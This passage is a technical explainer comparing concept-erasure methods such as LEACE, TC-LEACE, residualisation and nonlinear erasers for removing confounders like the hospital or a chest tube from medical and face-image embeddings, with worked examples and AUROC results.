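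In the table, the first number after LEACE averages 0.82 for ill patients and 0.18 for healthy ones. The third term is therefore 0.15 × 0.64 = 0.096, and the within-class terms sum to −0.096. LEACE offsets the association by making the embedding differ between hospitals within each class.

LEACE can leave linear leakage even when the target and confounder are unrelated. It removes only one direction for a binary confounder such as the hospital, but an encoder may record the hospital in one direction for ill patients and in another for healthy ones.

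*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second constraint to LEACE that keeps the embedding's covariance with the target unchanged. In the paper's tests, this tended to preserve accuracy better when the association was strong. The conflict remains, because keeping the third term forces the within-class terms to cancel it. For a binary confounder, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation on the edited embeddings makes the same predictions under either method. On the chest radiographs of He and colleagues, the two methods' results for retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009.

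### Predicting the damage

LEACE makes some pairs of patients harder to rank and others easier. In the table, the distance between ill patients from A and healthy patients from B shrinks from 1 to 0.4, while the distance between ill patients from B and healthy patients from A grows to 1.6. Suppose a linear score is normally distributed with the same spread in all four groups, and separates ill from healthy by Δ standard deviations at each hospital. After erasure, the AUROCs for these two kinds of pair are

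Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2) and Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function and β is the difference in prevalence. An original AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.70 for the first kind and 0.98 for the second. The first kind makes up 64% of all ill–healthy pairs and the second only 4%, so the overall AUROC falls to about 0.77.

Developers can therefore estimate this loss before they erase anything. On the face photographs, estimates from untreated embeddings differed from the measured loss by about 0.003 on average. These estimates do not apply to nonlinear classifiers, which lost far less.

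### Conditioning the eraser on the target

TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), which He and colleagues propose, uses the same formula with a different projection. It calculates the covariance between Z and C separately among ill and healthy patients, and removes those two directions instead of the overall one. The averages for A and B then match within each class of the fitting data. What remains overall is

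Cov(Z′,C) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(Z′,Y),

exactly the covariance that the diagnosis alone would produce. In the two-number example, TC-LEACE leaves the diagnosis untouched and replaces the hospital number with 0.8 for ill patients and 0.2 for healthy ones, the proportions of each who come from A.

Fitting TC-LEACE requires cases with both Y and C recorded, but the fitted map can be applied to cases with neither. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, instead fit a separate LEACE map for each class. A predicted label selects the map at the time of use, so a wrong prediction can select the wrong map. Their system also refits the maps every five epochs during training, because an encoder that is still training, unlike a frozen one, can learn to move the confounder into directions that a fixed map doesn't remove.

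He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE on the New Zealand radiographs, with collapsed lung as the target and chest tube as the confounder. The embeddings came from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest radiographs. They fitted the erasers on one set of patients, trained the chest-tube probes on a second, and tested on a third. The within-class probes also received the diagnosis. All figures are AUROCs.

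| | Untreated | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, within class, stronger probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within class, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, ordinary probe | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

TC-LEACE preserved about three quarters of the performance that the linear classifier lost under LEACE, with nearly the same within-class leakage. Keeping the tube as a shortcut does not fully explain this advantage, because the classifier also separated collapsed from healthy lungs better among patients without a tube, with an AUROC of 0.854 after TC-LEACE and 0.808 after LEACE.

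TC-LEACE mainly helps people who train linear classifiers, because a neural network lost little performance with either eraser. The tube remained detectable after either eraser, since a within-class AUROC of 0.77 is far above chance. With two other encoders, TC-LEACE again avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's performance loss, but its within-class leakage was 0.025 and 0.023 higher than LEACE's. Both increases were within the study's preset margin of 0.0785, which is wide because the measurements were noisy.

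Much of the linear leakage remaining after TC-LEACE came from estimation error. Only about 100 fitting images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate a direction accurately in embeddings of 768 numbers. In an exploratory test, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same embeddings they meant to release. Within the two classes, linear probes for the tube then scored 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The neural probe scored 0.740 and 0.655 respectively. An organisation can use this approach to share a fixed collection of embeddings, but not to process new patients.

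### Audits that miss the leakage

After LEACE, the tube was still detectable within each diagnosis, with an average AUROC of 0.771, but two common checks would have missed this. A linear probe on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, which LEACE guarantees whatever else the embeddings contain. An ordinary attack on new patients scored 0.804, below the label-only ceiling of 0.886, which could wrongly suggest that the embeddings reveal no more than the diagnosis does. The same attack would also have made LEACE look better than TC-LEACE, which scored 0.857, although their within-class leakage was almost the same.

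Eid and colleagues relied on the second check. On face photographs, with smiling as the target and sex as the confounder, an attacker predicted sex from their protected embeddings with 54.8% accuracy. Someone who knew only whether the person was smiling could reach 58.0%. They concluded that the embeddings reveal no more than the prediction of the target does. But the attacker reached only 56.9% on their unprotected embeddings, which would also have passed the check. They reported no within-class result that could distinguish the two.

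### When does conditioning the eraser help?

Across the CelebA pairs, the benefit depended on how strongly the target and confounder were associated. He et al. fixed 100 pairs in advance and kept the 85 with enough images for every combination of target and confounder. The absolute prevalence difference |β| ranged from almost zero to 0.684, but most associations were weak. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original within-class leakage, depending on the encoder, and TC-LEACE left slightly less.

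The main comparison used the part of the linear classifier's loss that comes from pairs of people with different confounder values. For the third of attribute pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE reduced this loss by 0.020 to 0.022, or about two thirds. In the middle third, it made almost no difference. In the weakest third, it was very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one.

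Averaged over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for twelve tests, which raised the p-values for the four encoders from between 0.014 and 0.039 to between 0.056 and 0.109. The improvement on the radiographs, where β was 0.77, was significant. These results fit the theory, which predicts little benefit when β is small, but the evidence for a large benefit in realistic medical data comes from a single target and confounder.

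### How can subtraction add information?

Weber and colleagues used a simpler method, residualisation. Like metadata normalization, it uses regression to subtract the confounders' linear effect, but it works on finished embeddings. On the embeddings from the restricted model, a linear probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507, while the average AUROC for diagnoses fell by only 1.4%. They checked the result only with linear models, and the method requires the confounders' values for every new patient.

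Needing the confounder is a problem when it is associated with the target. For example, an embedding that is 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones contains no information about the hospital beyond the diagnosis. Its average is 0.8 at hospital A and 0.2 at hospital B. Subtracting these averages gives the following values.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Healthy | −0.8 | −0.2 |

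The averages are now equal, but each value identifies the hospital. The subtraction used the hospital to calculate the correction, which added information about the hospital to the embedding. LEACE cannot add information this way because its map receives only the embedding. It would reduce this one-number embedding to a constant.

He and colleagues found the same effect on the radiographs. After residualisation, a neural network's within-class AUROC for detecting the chest tube rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with another medical encoder. Including the diagnosis in the regression, as Vento and colleagues did, is meant to prevent this effect.

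### Nonlinear erasers

Several recent methods also try to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering C. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) looks for a projection that gives the groups matching distributions, not just matching averages. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) trains a sequence of small networks on the finished embeddings to lower the HSIC between the embedding and C. A version that uses target labels also rewards dependence on Y, which helps preserve useful information, but its removal goal is still marginal independence.

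*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) trains an autoencoder on the finished embeddings. The encoder outputs the cleaned embedding, and the decoder also receives C, as in MOBER. The loss is the reconstruction error plus an HSIC penalty. The paper proves that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together preserve everything except the confounder. The proof requires all the other information to be independent of C. This is false in the hospital example, because that information includes the diagnosis, which is associated with the hospital. Training also may not achieve perfect reconstruction or perfect independence.

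The method did well on the biographies, where profession and gender are associated. When a probe's accuracy for gender was about 56%, close to chance, a classifier predicted the profession correctly about 74% of the time. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator's profession accuracy was 61% with profession labels and 56% without. The main test measured gender accuracy over all biographies, so it doesn't show how much gender information remained within each profession.

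KINDER, which Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (November 2026) describe in *KINDER*, turns each embedding into a longer list of nonlinear features,

√(2/M) cos(ωⱼᵀz + bⱼ), for j = 1 to M,

with ωⱼ and bⱼ drawn at random. It calculates average features for each group and projects out the directions in which the groups' averages differ. Optional further steps do the same for variances and higher moments. Only the chosen statistics are certain to match, and only under ideal conditions. Full independence follows if those statistics are rich enough to determine the whole distribution. Akbari and colleagues criticise earlier kernel methods because erasing linearly among nonlinear features protects only against classifiers that are linear in those features. The same concern applies to KINDER when it matches only averages.

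On the biographies, KINDER raised profession accuracy from 80.9% to 81.9% and reduced the largest gap in true-positive rates from 47.3 to 41.5 points. With LEACE, accuracy was 80.7% and the gap was 45.2 points. The main results are gaps in performance, which do not measure how much confounding information a new probe could recover. On hospital records, a network trained with KINDER inside it reached 92.0% accuracy with its own final layers, but only 80.6% when a linear probe replaced them.

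None of these nonlinear methods makes the embedding independent of C given Y, and He and colleagues offer no nonlinear version of TC-LEACE. A stronger marginal method does not solve the problem either. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) studies how much information can survive complete marginal erasure. The bounds for trained embeddings also apply here, so when C and Y are associated, a useful embedding would still leak information about C within classes.

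### Erasure compared with adversarial training

| | Labels for fitting | Labels for new cases | What must be trained | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | C | None | Nothing | No linear signal overall, on the fitting data |
| TC-LEACE | C and Y | None | Nothing | No linear signal within classes, on the fitting data |
| Residualisation | C | C | Nothing | No linear signal overall, in the corrected data |
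| Autoencoder of Simai and colleagues | C | None | A small network | Depends on ideal training and an independence assumption |
| Unconditioned adversary | C, and usually Y for the predictor | None | Usually the encoder | Marginal independence, if the adversary is optimal |
| Conditioned adversary | C and Y | None | Usually the encoder | Conditional independence, if the adversary is optimal |

Linear erasure takes much less computation than adversarial training. LEACE and TC-LEACE need only averages and covariances, followed by matrix calculations whose running time grows with the cube of the embedding's length. The 45 radiograph runs, including all the probes and classifiers, took about 22 minutes on one graphics processor. An adversary needs a new training run for every value of λ. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE,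 an earlier linear eraser, as a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the confounder and a linear map trained to prevent this. LEACE, which uses an exact formula instead, was about 100 times faster than RLACE in the tests of Belrose and colleagues and removed the information more completely.

Linear erasure is guaranteed to remove only linear information about the confounder, and only on the data used to fit the eraser. Adversarial training can in principle remove nonlinear information too, but it may fail without the adversary's loss showing it. It also lets the encoder learn new features for predicting the target to replace those it loses, whereas an eraser can use only the information already in the frozen model's embedding.

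The study by Eid and colleagues includes a direct comparison, but it is weak evidence. An attacker predicted sex 15.8 percentage points more accurately from a gradient-reversal baseline than from their system. This puts the attacker's accuracy at about 71% on the baseline, compared with 57% with no protection, so the baseline may have been poorly tuned. Their system also combined LEACE with gradient reversal and an MMD penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LEACE.

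Developers with a frozen encoder can still use an adversary by training a small network on top of the finished embeddings. They could also train that network with a conditional penalty such as CIRCE, which would aim to remove nonlinear confounding information within each class, something the erasers don't do. This approach would need the same within-class probes as any other trained method and, like TC-LEACE, patients from both hospitals in each class.
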